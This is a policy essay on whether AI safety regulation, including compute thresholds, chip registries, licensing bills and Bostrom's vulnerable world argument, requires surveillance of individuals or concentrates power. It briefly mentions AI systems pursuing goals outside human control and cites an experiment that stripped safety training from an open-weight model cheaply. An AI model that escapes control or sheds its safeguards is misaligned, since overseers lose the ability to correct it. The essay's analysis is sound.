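# Does AI safety policy lead to surveillance and centralized control?

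## What the critics claim and how to test it

AI safety policy covers the laws, executive orders and proposed treaties meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Its advocates worry about engineered pathogens, attacks on computer networks and AI systems that pursue goals of their own outside human control. Most of the rules bind companies, often only the largest, but critics argue that to enforce them, governments will end up checking the identity of people who rent computers, tracking where chips are and reading what people type into chatbots. They also argue that a few officials or executives will gain power over everyone's computing.

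Plan A, a 2026 proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly, would make chip factories, chip buyers and data centres register with the government and submit to inspections. Several readers called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". The essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replied that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way: factories and pharmacies register, inspectors visit, and most people never notice. The comparison is fair, but one detail helps the critics. By the essay's own account, pharmacies must also enter each sale to a patient in a database open to every doctor in the state, so the system keeps records about named people as well as inspecting factories. Much of the dispute is about whether AI rules also involve records about named people, or eventually will.

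### Who makes the criticism

The criticism took its present shape in mid-2023, a few months after the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs. *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), written for the free-market R Street Institute, argued against both controls on computing power and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for preventive policing. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) followed a month later and is the best-known statement of the criticism by an open-source developer.

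A second wave of criticism followed in 2026, after the US government began using its security powers against one AI company, Anthropic. The digital-rights group EFF objected on free-speech grounds. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complained in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blamed fear of superintelligence for making the industry less transparent and more consolidated. According to Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt, the chip designer Nvidia organised an open letter against limits on models that anyone can download. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

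Some of the clearest warnings come from people who favour regulation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware, but it also warns that the same tools could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

### Three claims that often run together

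Between them, these critics make three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The **necessity claim** holds that policymakers cannot reach a safety goal without individual monitoring, which means collecting data about identifiable people, such as their identity, location, messages or computer use. An example is the claim that nobody can stop unlicensed AI training without watching everyone who owns a fast computer. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported Thierer making roughly this point and calling the required surveillance "Orwellian." Some people inside AI policy come close to agreeing. A commenter on the forum post *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* quoted one of them as seeing "no plausible solution of a post-AGI world" without global surveillance or globally centralized power. (AGI, artificial general intelligence,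 is AI that matches people across most mental work.) The "or" leaves open a world with centralized power and no mass surveillance. Keep the Future Human, a site that argues for hard limits on AI, disagrees with the necessity claim. It argues that a worldwide cap on computation would need no privacy-shattering surveillance, because so few suppliers control the supply of chips.

This claim is the easiest of the three to check because it is about how a rule is enforced. It is false for a given rule if a regulator can catch violators using only what companies know about their own operations, and probably true if the rule can be broken on equipment that ordinary people own.

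The **extension claim** holds that a tool built to oversee companies will later be used on individuals. For example, identity checks that start with firms renting thousands of chips could end up covering a student who rents one for an afternoon. Only a track record can settle this. Evidence for the claim would include lowered thresholds, wider definitions, and records that pass from a safety regulator to the police. Evidence against it would include a statutory limit that holds for years, or a threshold that legislators raise as technology improves. Critics would also need to show what monitoring the safety rule added, because banks already report customers and chatbot companies already review some conversations without any AI safety law requiring it.

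The **abuse claim** holds that whoever has a safety power will use it for ends unrelated to safety. For example, a government might label a company a security risk because it turned down military work. EFF says this has happened. It reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models kill autonomously or spy on Americans, and that a court then blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction. The episode is evidence of how governments behave, but the power used was a tool for vetting suppliers that no AI safety advocate had designed. The injunction is evidence against the claim, since a legal check worked, at least for a time. The claim would be stronger if officials penalized one firm and spared rivals whose products carry the same risk, and weaker if they consistently enforced published standards.

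A licence requirement for five companies could work without monitoring any users and still give the licensing official enormous power to punish enemies. The abuse claim may well hold in that case, even though the necessity claim fails. Showing that chip inspections require no house searches therefore answers only the necessity claim.

### Where a rule can take hold

Governments can regulate AI at several layers, from chip factories down to individual users. Each layer down involves more parties, so enforcement requires more monitoring.

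*Compute* is the processing power used to train or run AI systems. The compute used in a training run is measured in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Several rules apply only above a threshold such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Sastry and colleagues put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, at 990 trillion operations a second and assume that developers get about 30 per cent of that. At this rate, 100,000 of the chips would need about 39 days to perform 10^26 operations. In early 2024, they estimated that renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million, far more than any consumer, university laboratory or start-up could afford.

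**Chips.** One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. They estimated that high-end AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule limited to those chips would not affect phones or laptops. Rules on chips can be drastic without being intrusive. Interviewed by Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger suggested that the most robust way to end the race to superintelligence would be to stop making advanced AI chips. That would be one of the harshest AI policies anyone has proposed, but inspectors could enforce much of it by visiting a few factories.

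Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. Safety rules did not cause this concentration, but it makes AI easier to regulate and a regulator's powers easier to misuse.

**Developers.** Sastry and colleagues counted only tens of organisations at the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) tracks the five largest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Some of these mainly rent their compute, so they are also data centre customers. A *developer-level rule* places duties on companies that build AI, and a regulator can enforce it without observing users. Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a design in which a company's yearly spending on AI research or compute would trigger rules on its overall conduct,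 including how it handles secrets and defends against sabotage by insiders.

**Cloud customers.** Most AI development runs on rented chips, and the customers range from OpenAI to individual doctoral students. The number of customers a rule affects depends almost entirely on its compute threshold. Sastry and colleagues judged that identity checks on direct buyers of very large amounts of compute would put almost no privacy burden on consumers. Without a threshold, the same checks would apply to every customer and amount to monitoring individuals.

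Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, too many for inspectors to visit. A rule for users would therefore barely work unless it relied on automatic data collection or informers.

Published models don't fit this ordering. A trained model is stored as a file of *weights*, which Lawfare describes as the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. While a developer keeps the file on its own servers, every user has to go through the company, which can refuse service or cut someone off. With *open weights*, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download, and users can then run the model without going through any company. Changing a downloaded copy is also cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model, with one graphics chip and $200. A regulator who wants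 to control what happens after publication can therefore only regulate the users.

The layers also shift over time, because better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year. Sastry and colleagues draw a distinction that explains much of the disagreement over necessity. If the aim is to oversee whichever models are currently the most capable, the targets will probably remain a few rich companies. But permanently keeping a fixed ability, such as help with designing a pathogen, out of everyone's hands requires extending enforcement to ever smaller machines.

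For a related reason, thresholds come to cover more models over time, even without a vote to change them. GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twice the threshold in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. This gives the extension claim some support, but only limited support, because the extra models will come overwhelmingly from companies and other organisations. The rule will reach smaller firms long before it reaches private individuals. Still, the forecast weakens the common reassurance that such a rule concerns only a handful of very large companies.

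### Five questions for every rule

The same five questions apply to each proposal, law and event.

1. **Who must prove their identity?** It may be a company that signs a form, every customer of a cloud service, or everyone who opens an account.
2. **What goes on record?** Sastry and colleagues describe hardware, still unproven, that might tell a regulator a single bit: this computation complied, or it did not. At the other extreme is a full log of someone's messages.
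3. **Who can see the record?** A safety agency is one answer. Police, chip vendors and hackers are others, and a central store of sensitive data attracts all of them.
4. **Who can act on it, and under what legal check?** The action may be a fine, a refused licence or a chip switched off from a distance. In the United States the check is partly constitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, examined licences for models and secrecy rules for AI research, and concluded that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms and outputs but does not rule out regulation. Ordinary safeguards such as judicial review and independent inspectors matter as well.
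5. **Does the rule fail if nobody observes individuals?** A yes here establishes the necessity claim for that rule.

The answers about identity and records show how much work it would take to extend a rule to individuals, while those about access and legal checks mostly concern the risk of abuse.

### A reporting duty and a forbidden file

An incident-reporting rule and a ban on possessing model weights can both aim to limit the damage from a dangerous model. The first requires the model's developer to report serious incidents, as the EU AI Act does. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that this duty exists to help identify and reduce systemic risk and to narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what governments know. The second is a hypothetical law that would make it a crime to possess the model's weights.

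| Question | Company must report incidents | Nobody may possess the file |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their identity? | The developer | Anyone who may have downloaded a copy |
| What goes on record? | The incident and the company's response | Downloads, and the contents of private devices |
| Who can see the record? | The regulator | Police, and perhaps internet providers |
| Who can act on it? | The regulator, with fines open to appeal | Police and prosecutors, with search warrants if the law requires them |
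| Does it fail if nobody observes individuals? | No | Largely, yes |

The reporting duty carries some risk to users. If an incident began with one person's misuse of the model, a carelessly drafted statute could require the report to include that person's conversations, which would change the answer about records. A legislature can fix this in the statute's wording and still keep the reporting duty.

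The ban on possession is harder to enforce, because someone can keep a copy of the weights on a drive in a drawer. It could still be partly enforced without scanning private machines. Police could act on tips and websites could take down public copies, which might greatly reduce the number of people who have the weights. Whether that is enough depends on the danger. If a model makes fraud easier, fewer copies mean less fraud. But preventing a catastrophe that one person could cause with a model requires finding every copy, which creates pressure to search everywhere.

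A legislature can avoid much of that pressure by acting earlier, on the companies that develop models. Plan A would forbid companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, and *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* stresses that this would not involve searching anyone's computer for existing ones. The drawbacks are that copies already in circulation stay there and governments gain the power to decide which new models the public may hold.

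## Bostrom's vulnerable world argument for universal surveillance

The fullest philosophical case for the necessity claim is in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is mostly about technologies other than AI. Bostrom asked what governments would have to do if some invention let almost anyone cause mass destruction. Part of his answer was constant surveillance of everyone. Thierer argued against both this idea and controls on computing power in the same report, and people often group the two together, but the reasons for them are different.

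### An urn with a black ball in it

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks luck, more than care, explains why nobody has drawn a black one yet.

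A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In Bostrom's main example, anyone can instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, and the physicist Leo Szilard discovers this in the 1930s. The US government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would guess the reason. Scientists abroad would discover the method too. Police could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, society survives without glass or electricity, under informant networks, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

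The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological progress will eventually give people abilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world first moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

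Bostrom calls the current state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition" and gives it three features. States cannot reliably stop a determined individual or small group from breaking the law. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so widely that a few people, whom he calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

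### Four kinds of vulnerability and four ways out

Mass destruction by individuals is only one of the dangers in the paper, and surveillance does not help equally with all of them.

| Bostrom's type | What goes wrong | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (Type 1) | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Yes, and it may be necessary |
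| "Safe first strike" (Type 2a) | States or other powerful actors gain by using a destructive technology | Doubtful, and it could make things worse |
| "Worse global warming" (Type 2b) | Huge numbers of people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons | Usually unnecessary, since authorities can penalize offenders afterwards |
| "Surprising strangelets" (Type 0) | A physics experiment, or something like it, turns out to be catastrophic by bad luck | Little, since nobody intends harm |

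Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. He rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and catastrophic in itself, but he favours slowing particular technologies, such as laser uranium enrichment, and speeding up protective ones.

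Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might lower the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would require. It could be one or many thousands, so halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if the number required falls between the old number and the new one.

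That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "high-tech panopticon", named after the prison design in which a guard can see into every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Bostrom says in a note that the Orwellian name is intentional. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may remove the tag only in spaces covered by other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both software and human overseers monitor the officers.

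Bostrom calculates that the world could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of its economic output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people that is about $1.1 trillion a year, and he thinks the savings on ordinary crime could plausibly exceed it. No AI rule under discussion comes close to this system, which could work only by observing individuals. It would identify everyone, record nearly everything and let police intervene before a crime.

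### Why one gap is too many

Some simple arithmetic, which is not in the paper, shows why the argument pushes toward total coverage. Suppose that a technology lets one person end civilization and that 80 people a year would try, or one in every 100 million. Then:

expected successes per year = attempts × share of attempts that police miss

To keep the expected number of successes below 0.01 a year, police can miss at most one attempt in 8,000 (0.01 ÷ 80). Even that target is lax, because at 0.01 a year the chance of at least one success within a century is about 63 per cent.

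Suppose that police catch every plotter they watch and none of the others, and that plotters are equally common everywhere. Then at most one person in 8,000 could go unwatched, or about a million people worldwide. One small country could break the scheme by refusing to join, especially once plotters started moving there. Bostrom also argues, without these numbers, that if a single misuse of a pathogen could kill billions, no state could be allowed to opt out of continuous surveillance, or of whatever other mechanism would prevent misuse almost perfectly. He compares a state that declined because it valued privacy to a failed state that harbours terrorists.

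Partial surveillance would work poorly under these assumptions. Watching 90 per cent of the population would still leave eight expected successes a year. In a note, Bostrom mentions a lighter version in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. But the authorities would have to tag all but one in 8,000 of the future attackers, and nobody can predict violence nearly that accurately.

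The other problem is false alarms. A system that wrongly accused one innocent person in a million each year would accuse about 8,000 people a year, or 100 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after losing a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people to stop each plotter.

This depends heavily on the assumed number of attempts. With one attempt every ten years, police could miss one in ten and still meet the target, and ordinary detective work might be enough. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would mean over 8,000 people, but he is imagining people who would each destroy a city. Nobody has measured how many people would try to end civilization, or how many would be competent enough to succeed.

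The formula also leaves out a factor. An attempt that police miss can still fail, so the full version is:

expected successes per year = attempts × share missed × share of missed attempts that succeed

If vaccines or protective equipment make 99 out of 100 undetected attempts fail, police can miss one attempt in 80 instead of one in 8,000. With a second, independent defence that is equally effective, such as control of a scarce ingredient, the expected number of successes drops to 0.008 a year without any surveillance of the public. Real defences are unlikely to be fully independent, since a group that can get around controls on materials may also be able to design a pathogen that evades vaccines. Still, surveillance is one of several ways to reduce the risk, and a government can choose whichever requires the least money and loss of liberty.

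### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom does not settle whether anyone should build the panopticon, and says he offers no judgment on the overall balance of arguments. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He adds that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The near-term measures he suggests are much narrower, and include background checks for staff in certain laboratories, customer checks by biotech suppliers, and having a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA so that people do not buy their own machines.

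Readers do have some grounds for thinking that Bostrom wants the panopticon, though. He writes in the first-page summary of policy implications that a general capacity to handle easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". He also argues against waiting until the danger is visible, because a surveillance system would take years to build, while a blog post explaining how to misuse a new laboratory result could spread in hours. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

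Bostrom lists many of the dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. People who believe that everything they say is on record may become guarded and conventional. A world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Even an unused system amounts to what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. As a safeguard, he suggests a design that runs only if several independent parties agree. He sees no fundamental technical barrier to this, but leaves open how likely it is to work in practice.

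### Objections and replies

Universal surveillance could be a mistake even if preventing catastrophe were the only thing that mattered, because governments would run it. States have killed millions of their own citizens, and interest groups often bend public agencies to their own ends. A government could use a system capable of finding every terrorist to find every opponent as well. If the system removed a 10 per cent chance of devastation but created a 10 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, it is hard to see what anyone would have gained, and nobody has a good estimate of either probability.

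Bostrom's defenders reply that his case is conditional. He asks what it would take to stabilize a vulnerable world, and openly leaves others to weigh most of the drawbacks. This is a fair answer to the charge that he advocates a police state. It doesn't help an official who wants to use the argument to justify an actual programme, because the official has to weigh those drawbacks.

Other critics say that better vaccines or protective equipment could replace surveillance. Defenders of the argument answer that a technology vaccines can contain is not a black ball, since a black ball devastates civilization by default. This is true by definition, but whether surveillance is needed then depends on the empirical question of whether a defence is possible. Bostrom says that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable. A stronger reply concerns timing, because someone can publish a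 recipe for a pathogen in an afternoon, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people before it protects them.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes two more modest measures. The first is to map possible technologies in advance, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that researchers can see roughly where the black balls are and avoid drawing them. Such a map might also show attackers where to look, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can backfire in this way.

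The second measure is to shrink the apocalyptic residual by deradicalizing people and resisting totalitarianism, which Ćirković believes turns some of its victims against humanity. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, harsher surveillance could produce more radicals, who would then seem to justify even harsher surveillance.

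A novel is weak evidence, but the mechanism fits the formula, because oppressive policing could raise the number of attempts while lowering the share that police miss. If the number of attackers doubled to 160, police could miss no more than one in 16,000. A system that cut the share missed by a factor of thousands would still reduce the number of attackers who get through, but a mediocre one might not.

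Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to the argument on political grounds. Governments have often used fear to justify emergency powers, and few prospects are more frightening than human extinction. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions still broadly underpinned the country's surveillance network two decades later. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack and to build up unprecedented military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found more people died in natural disasters where the executive had more emergency powers, even after controlling for severity. They see little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

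That record concerns systems much weaker than the panopticon, and a camera worn around every neck would presumably catch more. But a real government would build such a system in stages. If many people would attempt the act, the early stages would add very little safety while already giving officials a powerful tool against their opponents.

Whether the framing itself does harm is harder to settle. Cremer and Kemp refuse to treat the idea as a harmless thought experiment because Bostrom chose to publish it in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call the hypothesis the most dramatic sign so far of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead. Ćirković thinks that they misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures grow only in proportion to the threat. This reading of the paper seems right, but proportionality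 is a weak safeguard because officials would estimate the threat themselves and might have to keep the evidence secret. In the glass-and-metal story, for example, the government cannot explain its ban on physics without revealing how to make the bomb.

Defenders also point out that surveillance is only half of Bostrom's general solution. The other half is global governance, which he calls for because domestic police cannot stop their own government from striking first. He adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single superpower would be enough if it could impose its will on everyone else in an emergency. Critics who write only about the freedom tags overlook this half, but it is unlikely to reassure anyone who worries about centralized control.

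### How much of AI safety policy depends on this

Most AI safety policy does not depend on Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance. In another note, he groups a race to build superintelligent AI with "safe first strike" dangers, because the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. The race involves a small number of companies and states, and Bostrom doubts that watching ordinary citizens would help with such dangers. It might make a treaty easier to verify, but it could just as plausibly worsen conflict between states. Rules for the largest developers, inspections of chip factories and a worldwide cap on computing power therefore belong to the governance half of his argument. These policies may concentrate power dangerously, but someone can support all of them and still reject universal surveillance.

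The surveillance half becomes relevant when a finished AI model gives a dangerous ability to anyone who runs it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) discusses "recipes for ruin", which are cheap and simple instructions for causing a catastrophe. He thinks many disputes about AI risk are disagreements about whether such recipes exist. He also thinks proofs that an AI system is safe would not be enough, because they work only if good actors build the system. He suggests research into "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plots while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now. Nielsen thus explicitly links AI safety to universal surveillance, but he has no design for such a system, is very reluctant to accept the panopticon and suspects there are other solutions.

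Anyone can download open-weight models, so how good they are largely determines how many people could use a dangerous ability. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026 on its general index of capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities higher, at six to seven months, in October 2026, when the top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK government's AI institute had found a gap of four to seven months that summer.

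*How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, since developers can tune a model to public questions.

By any of these estimates, downloadable models will match today's best closed model within about a year. Restricting access to the closed model therefore delays wider access to its capabilities by only about that long, unless governments also stop developers from publishing open models. Once open models catch up, more people will be capable of an attempt, and a rule that first applied to a handful of developers would have to cover the public to have the same effect.

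This would still be a long way from Bostrom's scenario. Epoch AI's indexes do not measure whether a model lets a novice kill millions of people, and a model supplies only knowledge. An attacker also needs DNA, equipment and practice to make a pathogen, and the laboratory and supplier checks that Bostrom recommends apply at that point. These checks monitor individuals, but only those who work with dangerous biology. Cyberattacks have no comparable physical requirements. The main alternative to watching users for cyberattacks is to fix vulnerable software before the open models catch up. Based on the 2026 figures, defenders have roughly four to seven months to do this.

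## The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024

The most direct way to stop a dangerous ability from spreading is to make developers get a licence before they train or publish a model that has it. In 2023 some of the companies that would need a licence were asking for such a rule. The Washington Times (2023) reported that on 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government might combine licensing and testing for the "development and release of AI models above a threshold of capabilities". Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* adds that Altman wanted a new agency with the power to revoke licences, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon said much the same.

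Altman preferred a threshold based on what a model can do to one based on compute, but he was reluctant to tell senators which abilities were worrying. Developers can estimate the compute for a training run in advance, but they learn what a model can do only once it exists. A capability threshold can therefore determine which models need a licence for release, but a licence to train has to rely on a stand-in such as compute.

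Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) set out the case at length in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model can fail, and that models spread fast. In February 2023, for example, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. They presented licensing "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier models as one option, alongside a regulator that can punish violations. They suggested 10^26 FLOP as a level that probably no model had yet reached, and acknowledged that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law.

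*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned memo apparently from the same year, was more specific. It proposed one licence for gathering more than about 1,000 advanced chips, another for training runs that cost over roughly $10 million, and a third for releasing the finished model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* calls the same three-part scheme a promising strategy.

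### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, turned the idea into a full bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would create a federal agency and sort AI systems into four tiers. The group's *Model Legislation* (2024) invited congressional offices to use all or part of the text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* (2024).

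| Tier | What puts a system in it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, under 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At least 10^24 FLOP, and no reason to place it higher | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop and report if scores on set benchmarks reach 80 per cent |
| High concern | An ability that could pose major security risks, or performance near the frontier | Get separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment |
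| Extremely high concern | The agency would define this within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

The bill would also create a register of high-performance AI chips. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, quoted its terms in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, which would make it a crime to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered chip without the right form. The number of private people affected would depend on which chips count, and Mowshowitz wanted the bill to be more specific about that. If the register covered only data-centre chips, it would include few households, but it would still include someone who bought a single used chip.

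In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or halt frontier AI work for up to a year, or longer if Congress agreed. The head of the agency could act before the president did. Chilson wrote that this official alone could shut down the frontier industry for six months. Green-Lowe, the centre's director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (2024) that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval, and called Chilson's whole account "deeply misleading". Even so, one appointed official could stop an industry for two months. Mowshowitz dislikes emergency powers too, but asks what critics would want a president to do about an AI system that posed an imminent threat.

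Chilson and Green-Lowe also disagreed about open-source projects. Chilson claimed that these projects would have to verify every user's identity and make sure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called this false, but the reasons given in the letter, that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, do not exempt them from identity checks. By Mowshowitz's account, the agency would score applicants for a weights permit partly on whether they know who their customers really are, so Chilson seems closer to the truth here. Green-Lowe is closer on weather forecasting, which Chilson said the bill would govern and Green-Lowe described as fully exempt. Mowshowitz found it on a list of uses that qualify for a form of under two pages, which is lighter treatment than Chilson implied but not a full exemption.

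### Howard's argument

Howard answered the licensing proposals in a July 2023 essay, before this bill existed. He began it as an attempt to find flaws in *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Yonadav Shavit, one of that paper's contributors, helped him strengthen the essay.

Howard argues that a capable model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a device will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company that develops the model still have full access to it, so they can retrain, study and use it without the restrictions. If AI becomes very powerful, anyone who competes for money or power will need the same access.

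Howard expects people without authorized access to get restricted models anyway, because a model is a list of numbers and copying it costs almost nothing. Thieves can bribe or blackmail an insider. Governments and large companies can train their own models for perhaps $100 million at 2023 prices. Howard thinks limits on compute would also fail, because gamers own graphics chips that can train models and could pool them over the internet, as volunteers have done for the research project Folding@home.

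To close these gaps, a government would have to watch personal computers. Howard quotes Shavit's paper on monitoring chips, in which Shavit acknowledges that enforcing such rules exhaustively "would require surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which he considered ethically unacceptable. Howard replies that licensing cannot work without such surveillance, and that only bombing data centres and "global surveillance of all computers" would deliver the promised safety. Legal access to the full models would also narrow to a few companies, and the board that issued licences might become the most powerful group in the world.

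Howard's warning, like the case for licensing, assumes that AI becomes extremely powerful. If AI progress stalls, Howard expects licensing to do little harm beyond letting some companies bend a regulator to their own interests, and says "we can live with it".

### Training, releasing and possessing a model

Governments can license different acts. Lawfare noted that one licence could cover the whole process, or hardware owners, developers and companies that deploy models could each need their own. Howard does not distinguish between these acts, although his argument is much stronger against a licence to possess a model than against a licence to train one.

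A licence to train very large models is enforceable at data centres, so inspectors do not need to enter anyone's home. The owner of a building with 100,000 H100s knows who is renting them, and inspectors can compare the owner's declarations with the chipmakers' sales records.

The main objection is Howard's example of gamers training a model together over the internet. The licensing memo accepts that this is possible, but says the extra cost grows with the model's ability, because training normally uses chips placed close together with fast connections. Mowshowitz expected in 2024 that the method would stay very inefficient at dangerous scales for some time, and conceded that losing the ability to monitor compute would make every option worse. A project that needed many thousands of volunteers would also have to recruit them, probably in public, so police could pursue the organisers without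 inspecting each participant's computer. Shavit's concession is about exhaustive enforcement, which would have to catch small training runs as well. Licensing the largest runs doesn't require that, unless small runs become dangerous too.

A licence requirement for releasing a model is also fairly simple to enforce when the model is first released. If the company offers the model as a service, the regulator can see the service and order the company to stop. If the company publishes the weights, the regulator can punish it but cannot undo the publication. According to the memo, the model's spread is then "functionally unstoppable". The regulator therefore has to decide before release, and it has strong reasons to refuse a licence.

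To soften this, the Center for AI Policy's bill told officials to weigh the benefits of open development and forbade automatic refusals. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill's core ideas, thought the clause made no sense. The developer of an open model cannot trace its users, keep it out of particular countries, prevent people from modifying it or shut it down, and modified copies can lose their safety training. By his count, open models would fail five of the bill's eight original deployment tests, so a high-concern model with open weights would have to be illegal.

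Howard, arguing from the other side, also concluded that safety guarantees of this kind are incompatible with open frontier models. Only companies that keep the weights secret would be able to release frontier models, and the state could bring this about without searching any private computers. Howard's argument about centralization therefore holds even where the argument about surveillance fails.

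The surveillance argument does hold for a licence to possess or use a model. The Center for AI Policy's bill included such a licence. Each of its permits for weights covered one particular set, and using a frontier model without a permit was a misdemeanour. If the only copies are on a few companies' servers, inspectors can enforce such a rule by visiting those companies. After a leak like LLaMA's, the offenders are the people who downloaded the file, and inspectors would have to look for evidence on those people's own computers.

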